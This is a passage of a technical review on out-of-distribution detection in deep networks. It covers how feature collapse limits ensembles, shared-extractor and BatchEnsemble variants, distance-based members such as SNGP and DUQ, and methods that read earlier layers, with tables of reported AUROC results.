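The loss on the two training points is the same for 4x₁ and 2(x₁ + x₂), but weight decay penalizes 4x₁ more because its squared weights add up to 16 rather than 8. With weight decay, this linear problem also has only one minimum, so training reaches the same solution from every starting point and always produces a matching pair. A split pair requires a model with several minima, such as a deep network, and starting weights that lead to different ones.

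Both pairs fail at (5, 5), and linear members cannot avoid this, because any logit ax₁ + bx₂ that equals 4 at (1, 1) must equal 20 at (5, 5). The input is far from the training data but also far from the decision boundary, on the side where every member predicts the same class. Liu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of ensembles of ordinary networks, which mainly add uncertainty near the boundary and need not become less confident far from the data. A distance score would catch (5, 5), since its feature is 5 in either member of the split pair, compared with 1 for the nearest class. Distance and disagreement can therefore detect different inputs.

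### Transitional feature preservation

Benkert and colleagues give this idea a formal version, which they call transitional feature preservation. A distance constraint asks one feature extractor to keep inputs apart. Transitional feature preservation asks this only of several representations taken together. Let h₁(x), …, h_N(x) be the representations of an input, and let Δh be a function that combines them into one point in a new space. The condition is that, for every pair of inputs,

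d(Δh(x), Δh(x′)) = d(x, x′)

where each d is a distance suited to its space. Benkert and colleagues present deep ensembles as the classic example, with the members' feature extractors supplying the representations. Each member remains free to compress its input, which avoids their main objection to distance constraints. They warn that nothing guarantees the condition for an ensemble, because all the members can collapse an input together, and they prefer to take the representations from different layers of one network.

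Whether the condition holds depends heavily on how Δh is defined. In the split pair, if Δh lists both features, it returns (x₁, x₂) and preserves every distance. But Benkert and colleagues describe the useful signal as the difference, or spread, between the representations. If Δh is the difference x₁ − x₂, then (1, 1) and (5, 5) both map to zero, even though they are 5.7 apart and the two features together distinguish them.

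No single measure of disagreement can satisfy the equation in general, because one number cannot preserve the distances between points on a plane, let alone between images. A detector only needs unfamiliar inputs to produce more disagreement than familiar ones.

Listing all the features also eases the dimension problem that Smith and colleagues identified. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so it cannot preserve all distances between CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. Six ResNet-18s have 3,072 features between them, which removes that obstacle, but the six networks won't necessarily keep different information.

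In practice, ensembles rarely compare features directly, because the fifth feature in one network has no particular connection to the fifth feature in another. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless unless the networks' features are aligned first. The usual disagreement score compares class probabilities, which have the same meaning in every member but carry less information than the features. If an aeroplane has features typical of a dog in one member and very strange features in another, the members will disagree only if the strange features also change the second member's prediction.

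### Ensembles that share a feature extractor

Training and running several full networks takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles reduce it by sharing most of one network among their members. The last-layer ensemble shares the most. It has a single feature extractor h and several output layers, or heads, whose disagreement is the uncertainty score.

Such an ensemble cannot undo feature collapse. Head k computes the logits W_k h(x) + b_k. If an aeroplane x and a dog x′ have the same features, then

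W_k h(x) + b_k = W_k h(x′) + b_k for every k

The heads may disagree with one another, but they disagree exactly as much about the aeroplane as about the dog. This holds for any number of heads and for heads with several layers. Training the heads and the extractor together might change which information the extractor keeps, but the trained heads can still use only that information. If the features are close but not identical, the heads could in theory magnify the difference, but fitting the training labels does not train them to do so.

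*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats feature collapse as a property of the shared extractor that diversity among heads cannot repair, and it addresses the separate problem that heads tend to converge on the same function. This convergence is expected when the extractor is frozen and the heads are linear, because training each head is then a convex problem, with no separate local minima in which different heads could settle.

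Gillis and colleagues found that one remedy, penalising heads for having similar weights, makes the weights very different but can leave the predictions almost unchanged. In an experiment on handwritten digits, each head had two layers and the penalty applied to the lower one. A measure of how much the heads' activations differed was 0.015 with or without the penalty, because the upper layer cancelled the penalty's effect.

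Their covariance method acts on the activations instead. Each head first turns the shared features into its own short vector of D numbers. For a batch of N inputs, the method joins the vectors of all K heads, centres them, and stacks them into a matrix Z with N rows and KD columns. It then adds the following penalty to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

(1/KD) · ‖(1/N) ZᵀZ − I‖²

The matrix (1/N) ZᵀZ records how the activations vary together, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is smallest when every activation has a variance of one and no two are correlated, so a head that copies another increases it. On the digits, the penalty raised the diversity measure from 0.015 to 0.520 and the AUROC for unseen digit classes from 0.888 to 0.944.

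Gillis and colleagues also compared several scores on the features of one frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The "similar" OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the "distant" ones showed house numbers, handwritten digits and textures.

| Score | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, distant images |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 32 heads, no penalty | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Disagreement of 32 heads, weight penalty | 0.843 | 0.892 |
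| Disagreement of 32 heads, covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Distance to nearby training features | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The covariance penalty clearly improved the heads, but 32 heads only matched the original network's softmax confidence. Distance to the training features did better than either. So when the shared features do contain a sign that an input is unfamiliar, disagreement between heads may not be the best way to detect it.

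More disagreement doesn't always improve detection. Gillis and colleagues trained a small network on five CIFAR-10 classes and compared ensembles of ten. The covariance penalty made the heads' predictions on familiar images vary about 170 times as much as the weight penalty did, recovering much of the variation in a deep ensemble. But it lowered the AUROC against house numbers from 0.679 to 0.605. They attribute this to the small network's weak features. The design of the penalty may also contribute, because it applies to training images and so encourages disagreement on familiar inputs, where detection depends on the members agreeing. Even with the stronger ResNet-18, raising λ from 0.5 to 4 reduced the AUROC to 0.765 on similar images and 0.833 on distant ones.

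### BatchEnsemble

Sharing weights does not have to mean sharing features. BatchEnsemble, the method of Wen and colleagues, varies the weights inside each layer. If W is a layer's shared weight matrix, member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where r_i and s_i are vectors that belong to that member and ∘ multiplies matching entries. This is the same as multiplying the layer's inputs by r_i and its outputs by s_i. Four members add only about 10% to the number of weights in a ResNet-32. Because the members can differ from the first layer onwards, an input may have ordinary features in one and unusual features in another, and the argument about shared extractors does not apply.

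In the two-class example, suppose the shared weights give the logit 2x₁ + 2x₂. A member with r = (1.5, 0.5) computes 3x₁ + x₂, and a member with r = (0.5, 1.5) computes x₁ + 3x₂. Both still have a logit of 4 at (1, 1). But rescaling the inputs has changed which direction each member ignores, so they disagree at (4, −2), where the matching pair could not detect anything unusual. Their logits there are 10 and −2, and the mutual information is about 0.50 nats.

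But rescaling cannot restore an input that the shared weights have dropped. If the shared logit is 4x₁, with a weight of zero on x₂, every member computes some multiple of x₁, whatever its value of r. Fully separate networks don't have this limitation, because each has its own weight on x₂.

BatchEnsemble members also need to be made different from one another. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that the starting values of r and s affect performance and compares three choices. Two draw the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, and the third sets each entry to 1 or −1 at random. Members start out almost identical with a standard deviation of 0.1, while random signs give any two members opposite signs on about half the entries. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still associate the strongest uncertainty estimates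 with ensembles of full networks that have reached different solutions.

### Members that measure distance

Since disagreement misses inputs such as (5, 5) and distance can miss inputs such as (1, −1), combining them makes sense. The best-tested combination is an ensemble of SNGP models, in which every member has spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer. Liu and colleagues trained ensembles of ten and compared them with ensembles of ordinary networks. They tested them on the usual image datasets, requests to a chatbot, and bacterial DNA. For the chatbot, the OOD inputs were requests that none of its 150 services could handle. For the DNA, they came from 60 classes of bacteria unseen in training. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

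| Familiar and OOD data | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ordinary ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |

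The SNGP ensemble beat the ordinary ensemble on all six tests, by 0.005 to 0.026. It also beat a single SNGP model on five. The exception was CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the single model led by 0.008, which is well within the variation between runs.

On images, ensembles and distance-based models seem to help with different problems. Ensembling ordinary networks did little for detecting house numbers but helped more when the OOD images were similar to the training data. A single SNGP model helped most on house numbers and less on similar images. This fits the idea that ensembles add uncertainty near decision boundaries, where more of the similar images probably lie, and that distance-based models add it farther away.

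Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembling does not repair the weaknesses in its members' representations. Their results support improving the members as well as adding more of them, but are weaker evidence about feature collapse than this conclusion suggests. Liu and colleagues also tested ensembles whose members had only one of SNGP's two changes. With only the Gaussian process layer, the CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 0.970 against SVHN and 0.920 against CIFAR-100, as good as the full version. With only spectral normalisation, it scored 0.952 and 0.914, close to the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer raised the score by 0.010 against SVHN and by 0.002 against CIFAR-10.

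Most of the improvement on images therefore came from the output layer. An output layer can use only the information the feature extractor passes on, so the extractors must have preserved useful differences even without the constraint, but an ordinary output layer used them poorly. The image tests used the largest averaged class probability as the score, so they measure the benefit of averaging better models, not the value of disagreement between them.

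### Averaging distances and measuring disagreement

There are several ways to combine distance-based members, and the choice determines which inputs the ensemble detects. Suppose each member of the split pair has a DUQ-style score. One member's feature is x₁ and the other's is x₂. Both have centroids at −1 and 1, and the kernel value for each class is again exp(−d²).

At (1, −1), the two members match the input to different classes. Each has a kernel value of 1 for the class it matches and 0.02 for the other, so both certainties are 1. Averaging the certainties gives 1, which makes the input appear familiar, and measuring their variation doesn't reveal the disagreement because they are equal. Averaging the kernel values for each class before computing the certainty gives 0.51 for both classes, so the ensemble's certainty is only 0.51.

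At (5, 5), all the kernel values are nearly zero, so either order gives a certainty close to zero and flags the input, even though the members agree.

Averaging certainties still helps when an input collapses in only some of the members. Suppose an aeroplane has a certainty of 0.98 in one member and 0.20 in each of four others. The average is 0.36, low enough to look suspicious if familiar images usually score near 1. The average is just as low if all five members predict "dog", a case that comparing predicted classes would miss. With densities such as DDU's, a member whose features have a small scale can produce enormous values and dominate the average. Averaging the logarithms avoids this, since a change of scale then adds the same constant for every input.

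Chen, Li and Yang (2022) present the closest published method to an ensemble of DUQ models in *Batch-Ensemble Stochastic Neural Networks for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They designed it to overcome feature collapse, assuming that different members will converge to different minima. Its members classify by distance to class features and train with DUQ's one-versus-rest loss and gradient penalty. Each class has a set of vectors instead of one centroid, and a small network generates these vectors from the class label and random noise. An extra penalty stops the vectors from shrinking to a point. BatchEnsemble layers turn one network into several members.

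The method predicts a class by averaging the members' kernel values for each class, but it computes its OOD score differently. For each member, it divides the negative squared distances by the exponential of the smallest squared distance and applies a softmax, so the probabilities become nearly equal when the input is far from every class. It then averages these probabilities over the members and takes the entropy. In the split pair, this score is about 0.69 at both (1, −1) and (5, 5), compared with 0.09 at (1, 1). The score therefore detects both kinds of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't distinguish distance from disagreement.

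With four members, the method had an AUROC of 0.940 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.921 for Chen and colleagues' own run of DUQ. This comparison does not isolate the effect of ensembling, because the method also changes the class features and the score. A more direct test varied the number of members on Fashion-MNIST. With handwritten digits as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.945 with one member to 0.956 with two, 0.961 with four and 0.972 with eight. With notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, the AUROCs were 0.963, 0.955, 0.970 and 0.969, differences within the variation between runs. Larger ensembles also used smaller training batches, which Chen and colleagues suspect limited the performance of the eight-member version.

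The gradient penalty still helped when models were ensembled. With four members, every positive penalty strength that Chen and colleagues tried gave better detection than no penalty, although the exact strength made little difference. They measured only the final scores, so it is unclear whether the extra members helped because they collapsed different inputs or simply because averaging reduced noise.

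## The case for reading earlier layers of a single network

An ensemble gets several representations of an input by training several networks. But a single deep network also computes many representations, because each layer turns the previous layer's output into new features. If the last layer gives an aeroplane the same features as a dog, an earlier layer may still give them different features. A detector could use that difference in the same forward pass.

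### What the earlier layers keep

Exact collapse can spread with depth but never reverse, since each layer works only from what the previous one passes on.

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, observed this in the earlier two-number example, where the label depends only on x₁. They trained two small residual networks, one with spectral normalisation and one without, and then moved a test point along x₂. In the network without normalisation, the first layer kept the point away from the ordinary data, but later layers placed it among ordinary points. In the normalised network, the point stayed distinct up to the last hidden layer.

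Two ensemble members can each keep information that the other discards, like the split pair whose features were x₁ and x₂, but a later layer of a network contains no information about the input that the earlier layers lack. Benkert and colleagues prove that all the layers together hold at least as much information about the input as the last layer. Their derivation also implies that the layers together hold exactly as much as the first layer alone.

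By the same reasoning, the raw pixels hold the most information, yet distances between pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two images are. The main objection to using early layers is that they have a milder version of this problem. They may respond strongly to lighting or background, so a distance score could flag an ordinary cat because it is on an unusual carpet. Benkert and colleagues found that early outputs on their own gave poor uncertainty scores, which they attributed to this irrelevant detail.

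### TULIP

TULIP (transitional uncertainty with layered intermediate predictions), the method of Benkert and colleagues, scores an input at several depths and learns how much weight to give each score. It adds a small internal classifier after every third block of a residual network. Each internal classifier pools the features at that point, passes them through a linear layer and ends in the same kind of Gaussian process layer as SNGP. Training minimises the average classification loss across the internal classifiers and the main network.

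For a new input, the main network predicts the class, and each internal classifier produces an uncertainty score

u = K / (K + Σ exp(g_k))

where K is the number of classes and g_k is the logit for class k. With ten classes, u is 0.06 if one logit is 5 and the others are zero, and 0.5 if all ten are zero. The Gaussian process layer shrinks the logits towards zero as its variance grows, so u should rise for inputs far from the training data.

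The final score is a weighted average of the internal scores, Σ r_i u_i / Σ r_i. To fit the weights r_i, TULIP sets aside 10% of the training images, ignores their labels and counts how often the predicted class switches from one internal classifier to the next. For example, the predictions cat, cat, dog, cat, cat contain two switches. Images with many switches count as uncertain and the rest as certain, with the average number of switches as the usual cutoff. A logistic regression then learns to predict this division from the internal scores, and its coefficients become the weights. (The formula in the paper labels images with few switches as uncertain, which contradicts the explanation around it. The slip is harmless, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of every coefficient and dividing by their sum cancels the reversal.)

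This procedure needs no OOD images, but it assumes that weights fitted to familiar images also suit unfamiliar ones. The familiar images that cause switches are probably hard or ambiguous, and the layers that best predict those switches may not be the best for detecting house numbers.

The fitted weights carried over well to the test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, giving an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.840 for equal weights. An ordinary network of the same depth scored 0.927, so weighting the layers' scores equally was worse than using the last layer alone.

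The Gaussian process layers mattered at least as much. Without them, TULIP's AUROC fell to 0.811 even with fitted weights. The experiment did not include a control network with a Gaussian process on its last layer only and no spectral normalisation, so it is unclear how much of TULIP's lead over the ordinary network comes from reading earlier layers.

### What Proposition 4.1 guarantees

Benkert and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, Proposition 4.1, that the layers of one network can satisfy transitional feature preservation, the condition that several representations together preserve the distances between inputs. It assumes that the first layer never gives two different inputs the same features. If d_l(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs' features at layer l, the proposition says that there are weights r_l for which

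Σ r_l d_l(x, x′) = d(x, x′)

The proof divides the distance after each layer by the distance before it. Call this ratio ρ_l(x, x′). The distance at layer l is the input distance multiplied by all the ratios up to that layer, so

Σ r_l d_l(x, x′) = C · d(x, x′), where C = Σ r_l · ρ₀(x, x′) · … · ρ_l(x, x′)

The proof then chooses the weights so that C = 1.

The ratios depend on the pair of inputs, so weights that make C equal 1 for one pair generally fail for another. Suppose the first layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.1x₂) and the second keeps only x₁. The first layer collapses nothing, as the proposition requires. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart in the input and at both layers, so r₀ + r₁ must be 1. The points (0, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart in the input, 0.1 apart at the first layer and 0 apart at the second, so r₀ must be 10 and r₁ must be −9. But these weights make the distance between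 (0, 0) and (1, 1) about 1.05 instead of 1.41, so no fixed weights work for all three pairs.

If the weights may change with each pair, the proposition is trivially true, because r₀ can be set to d(x, x′)/d₀(x, x′) and every other weight to zero. But calculating r₀ then requires the input distance, which the sum was supposed to recover.

With fixed positive weights, the sum still gives a weaker guarantee that it is never zero for two different inputs, because the first layer always adds a positive amount. If the first layer preserves at least a fraction L₁ of every input distance, the sum preserves at least a fraction r₀L₁. One would then need to constrain only the first layer, not the whole network. The theorem that rules out preserving distances in fewer dimensions needn't apply to that layer, since the first layer of a typical CIFAR-10 ResNet turns 3,072 pixel values into 65,536 numbers.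 But the preserved difference can be very small. With both weights at 0.5, the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) are only 0.05 apart in the sum, compared with 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 0).

TULIP doesn't have even this guarantee, because it takes its first reading after several layers and its logistic regression can produce negative weights. It also combines uncertainty scores instead of distances between pairs of inputs. Each score comes from a classifier trained on the labels, and this training can lead the classifier to ignore x₂ in the two-number example, just as it can with the main network.

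### A Gaussian process on every layer

The deep Vecchia ensemble of Jimenez and Katzfuss uses a network that is already trained, but the method applies only to regression. It passes the training data through the network, stores the features at each layer and fits a separate Gaussian process to each set. To reduce computation, each Gaussian process uses the Vecchia approximation, which uses only a point's nearest neighbours. A point's neighbours can differ from layer to layer.

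For a test input, the Gaussian process at layer k predicts a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k². The ensemble combines them as follows:

1/σ² = Σ β_k/σ_k² and μ = σ² Σ β_k μ_k/σ_k²

The weights β_k add up to one, and in the version that Jimenez and Katzfuss favour they are proportional to 1/σ_k². This weighting is meant to limit the influence of irrelevant detail. If distances at an early layer have little to do with the target, that layer's predictions have a large variance and receive little weight.

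The same rule reduces the influence of a layer that has merged training points with different targets, because its Gaussian process must treat the differences between those targets as noise. Jimenez and Katzfuss demonstrated this with points along an S-shaped curve. Some points with different targets were separate after the network's first layer but had merged by the last. Using all three layers reduced the mean squared error from 0.065 to 0.018.

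They also compared the full method with its individual layers and with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on data from a simulated robot arm and data on bicycle rentals.

| Model | Robot arm | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 only | −0.857 | −4.361 |
| Layer 2 only | −1.575 | −4.423 |
| Layer 3 only | −1.723 | −4.504 |
| Layer 4 only | −1.726 | −4.454 |
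| All four layers | −1.810 | −4.469 |
| Five networks | −1.716 | −3.516 |

The first layer was by far the worst on the robot arm, which is consistent with the objection to early layers. Combining the layers worked about as well as choosing the best one, and it gave better probabilities than five separate networks. The five networks had a slightly smaller prediction error on the robot arm, 0.042 compared with 0.046.

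These results are on familiar data, and the way the method combines layers looks poorly suited to detecting feature collapse. Suppose an OOD input is far from the training data at an early layer, where its variance is 1, but has collapsed onto training data at a late layer, where its variance is 0.01. The late layer gets 99% of the weight, so the combined variance is 0.0101 and the early layer's high variance has almost no effect. Even with equal weights, the combined variance would be only about 0.02.

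Disagreement between the layers' predictions doesn't raise the variance either. If two layers predict 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, the combined prediction is 5 with a variance of 1. Taking the largest variance across the layers would catch both problems, but it would also bring back the false alarms from irrelevant detail.

### Choosing one layer

Probabilistic skip connections, a method for classifiers that Jimenez and Katzfuss also introduced in 2025, use the layer that offers the best compromise. The method first rules out the collapsed layers, using the variance ratio and the 0.2 cutoff described earlier. Among the rest, it picks the layer where assigning each validation image to the class with the nearest average is most accurate. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, it combines the layers just before and after the collapse. The accuracy requirement helps exclude layers dominated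 by lighting or background, where the nearest class average would often be the wrong one.

The chosen layer's output can be large (131,072 numbers for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10), so the method compresses it with a Tucker decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis that can reduce the number of image positions and the number of features at each position separately. It then fits DDU's Gaussians to detect OOD inputs and a linear model to predict the class. The compression settings need some care because certain ones pushed a previously uncollapsed layer below the 0.2 threshold.

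The premise held on CIFAR-10, where several of the layers before the collapse in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about as accurate as the last layer. Spectral normalisation delayed the collapse until the final layer, so an earlier layer of the ordinary network resembled the last hidden layer of the normalised one on both measures.

The evidence on OOD detection is narrower. With ordinary and ambiguous digits as the familiar data and Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with or without the method, so the test was too easy to show whether the method helped. The AUROC of VGG-16, which has no residual connections, rose from 0.93 to 1.0 with the method. This is good evidence that an earlier layer can retain a difference between familiar and OOD data that the last layer has mostly lost. However, the AUROC for telling ambiguous digits from clear ones fell slightly, from 0.98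 to 0.95.

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested the method on CIFAR-10 using only familiar images. It reduced the calibration error of a wide residual network from 2.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The class probabilities became more trustworthy, but the test doesn't show whether the method can detect unfamiliar images.

### Joining early and late features

A single distance score can also combine features from two depths. *Don't Collapse Your Features* combines 128 features from the second of a ResNet-18's four stages with 512 from the last, then computes a Mahalanobis distance from them. The theory is that the earlier features describe texture and colour and the later ones describe objects. If backgrounds vary widely in training, an unusual background adds little to the distance, which limits the effect of irrelevant detail on the score.

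Adding the earlier stage raised the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 0.9270 to 0.9366. The paper reports a larger gain from this change, to 0.9483, but that figure comes from a version that also drops CenterLoss. The AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.916 on house numbers and from 0.986 to 0.998 on random noise, but barely changed on CIFAR-100 photographs, from 0.897 to 0.896. We would expect this pattern if early features mainly reveal unfamiliar textures. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the average gain of 0.0096 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.0085 between runs of the two-stage version.

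The design may also lose some of the information it tries to keep. According to the paper's equations, the joined features pass through another layer trained for classification before the method measures any distance. That layer can again discard texture information that doesn't help predict the label. The paper's diagram, however, shows the joined features going directly into the distance score.

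### Carrying a warning forward

*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which every layer measures how far its input is from a set of centroids, using a kernel like DUQ's. If the input is far from all of them, the layer's output is close to the zero vector, which signals to the next layer that the input is unfamiliar.

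Stacking such layers created its own form of feature collapse. Training tended to leave one class without nearby centroids, so its examples mapped to zero, and a later layer then placed a centroid at zero to recognise them. Anything far from the training data also mapped to zero, so the network confidently assigned it to that class.

To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues multiply each layer's output by a factor that depends on the layers before it. In the simplest version, the factor after layer l is

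D_l = (largest kernel value at layer l) × min(1.05 · D_{l−1}, 1)

with D₀ = 1. If an input's largest kernel value is 0.1 at the first layer and 1 at the next two, the factor goes from 0.10 to 0.105 to 0.11. The network's final confidence can then be at most about 0.12, even if the later features look perfectly normal. Training at first defeated this mechanism by producing a very wide centroid in each layer, which kept the factor near 1 everywhere, so the full version also penalises width.

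A four-layer network of this kind distinguished handwritten digits from Fashion-MNIST images with an AUROC of 0.95. However, repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 makes deep versions hard to train, and the design has no convolutions. For photographs, Khanna and colleagues therefore put it on top of a frozen feature extractor. This combined design can flag an unfamiliar input only after the extractor's last layer, which is too late if the extractor has already merged that input with a training class.

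Their experiments still give some evidence that extra layers lose useful information. They trained classifiers with one to four layers on CIFAR-10 features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Adding ordinary ReLU layers made OOD detection worse, while adding radial-basis layers made it slightly better.

But a simpler score often did even better than the radial-basis network. This score, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. With DINOv2 features and OOD images similar to CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.960 for the radial-basis network and 0.867 for softmax confidence.

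## Do ensemble members collapse in the same way?

Reading earlier layers helps if a network computes something useful before it discards the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. An ensemble needs its members to discard different evidence. If all five members map an aeroplane to the same features as a dog, the ensemble uses five times as much compute as one network and still fails to detect that the aeroplane is unfamiliar.

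Experiments on this question measure either features or predictions, and the two measurements can lead to different conclusions. At the point (5, 5) in the two-member example, both members of the split pair predict the same class with near certainty, although the point's features are far from those of either class. Agreement between predictions therefore doesn't prove that the features have collapsed, but a score based on disagreement will still fail to flag the input as uncertain.

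### Two moons and spirals

The clearest failures come from toy data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble on the two moons dataset and plotted its uncertainty across the plane. Uncertainty was high only along the boundary between the classes and low everywhere else, even far from the training points. They attribute this to the members generalising in nearly the same way, with each dividing the plane along a similar diagonal line.

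The plot supports this explanation, even though it shows the entropy of the averaged prediction rather than the disagreement between members. The disagreement cannot exceed that entropy, so it must be close to zero wherever the entropy is.

Benkert and colleagues got the same result on points arranged in spirals, where an ensemble was uncertain only near the decision boundaries. They present this as a case of all the members collapsing features to the same point. But their plot also shows uncertainty, not features, and members with the same decision boundary could produce the same pattern without any feature collapse.

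On two moons, features collapsed in DUQ without its gradient penalty, but it is unknown whether they also collapsed in the ensemble's ordinary networks.

### Does harder data make members differ?

Ensembles did better on images. The table gives the AUROCs that van Amersfoort and colleagues measured, with Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, SVHN |
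|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of 3 | – | 0.926 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Ensemble of 10 | – | 0.941 |
| Ensemble of 15 | – | 0.942 |
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a five-member ensemble closed only 11% of the gap between a single network's score and a perfect score, and DUQ did far better. On CIFAR-10, a five-member ensemble closed 29% of the gap and slightly outperformed DUQ, though by less than the variation between runs. This is consistent with what van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect, that ensemble members can differ more on complex datasets.

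The CIFAR-10 results also suggest a limit. Going from ten members to fifteen raised the AUROC by only 0.001. A standard formula shows why averaging runs out of benefit. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the error of the average over M members has variance

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/M)

With c = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.60 for five members, 0.55 for ten and 0.53 for fifteen, and it never falls below 0.5. AUROC doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the pattern is similar. It fell short of a perfect score by 0.094 with one network and by 0.058 with fifteen, so more than half of the single network's shortfall seems to come from mistakes that the members share. Some of those mistakes may come from the output layers rather than the features.

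The explanation about complexity is plausible, but these two tests can't confirm it because they also differ in architecture and OOD images. The Fashion-MNIST networks had three convolutional layers, while the CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s. A fairer test would keep the architecture and OOD images the same, train ensembles on datasets of increasing difficulty, and measure disagreement directly. If the explanation is right, disagreement about those images should increase with the difficulty of the training data.

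*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured how ensembling affects classification accuracy on synthetic datasets in which the researchers controlled how simple each feature was. When several features were equally simple, separately trained networks relied on different ones, and an ensemble of them classified test data better than its members. When one feature was simpler than the rest but noisier, all the networks learned essentially the same decision boundary and made mistakes on the same inputs, so ensembling didn't help.

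This suggests that difficulty matters less than the number of equally simple ways to do the task. A model can probably recognise a car in a photograph by its wheels, windows or headlights. Two moons has fewer such options, and if a hard dataset has one obvious shortcut, the ensemble members might also all rely on it.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that separates them, even when more complex features also predict the label. Ensemble members that all find this direction will all ignore changes at right angles to it. The paper also reports that networks trained on real image datasets depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

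### Evidence from features

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, came closest to measuring shared collapse. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a trained ResNet-18 gave the resulting image almost the same features as the training image. This deliberately created a case of feature collapse. They then checked whether a second network, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, also gave the two images almost the same features.

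They used CKA (centred kernel alignment), a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1, to compare the second network's features for the two sets of images. The table gives their results for ordinary and adversarial training. Where there are two figures, the images were constructed for each network in turn.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two networks' features on ordinary images | 0.967 | 0.937 |
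| Similarity of the second network's features for original and constructed images | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.934, 0.939 |
| Constructed images given the same class by both networks | 52%, 35% | 89%, 90% |

With ordinary training, the networks differed a lot in which inputs they collapsed. They often put a constructed image in different classes, which is the kind of disagreement an ensemble needs. But they still agreed well over 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, so the collapse was partly shared.

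Adversarial training made the two networks collapse almost the same inputs, because it explicitly trains both networks to ignore certain changes. Other training methods that specify what to ignore, such as random cropping and recolouring, might have a milder effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on 5,000 to 45,000 images, in steps of 5,000, and compared each network with the one before. The overlap in what the networks ignored grew with the amount of data and then levelled off. With ordinary training, two networks had more in common in their early layers than in their later ones.

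The images in this experiment are very different from natural OOD inputs. Nanda and colleagues built them to fool one network, so they probably depend on quirks that a second network doesn't share. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal may collapse because of more general features, such as fur and four legs, and then every member is likely to make the same mistake.

CKA can also overstate shared collapse because it subtracts the average from each set of features before comparing them. If the second network moved every constructed image the same large distance from its original in the same direction, CKA would be 1, even though a distance score could detect all of them.

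An ensemble of fewer than six ResNet-18s must have some shared collapse, because its members have fewer features in total than a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. But the theorem from Smith and colleagues doesn't show whether any of the images that collapse in every member would look like realistic photographs.

The table also shows why comparing two networks on ordinary images, as is usual, reveals little about collapse. The networks treated the constructed images quite differently, despite a similarity of 0.967 on ordinary ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA is sensitive only to the directions in which features vary most. After neural collapse, those are the directions that separate the classes, and any two accurate networks will share them. CKA would hardly register differences in the remaining directions, where OOD images often stand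 out.

A different measure, PWCCA, can give the opposite impression. The same paper used it to compare two copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. By this measure, the seventh layers of the two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that separately trained networks varied widely in how well they detected OOD inputs, even though they all did well on familiar data. Their features also differed. The variation in detection is evidence against identical collapse, because a distance score should work about equally well on all the networks if they collapsed exactly the same inputs. But the networks could still all fail on some of the same inputs and vary only on the rest.

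### Does disagreement add anything?

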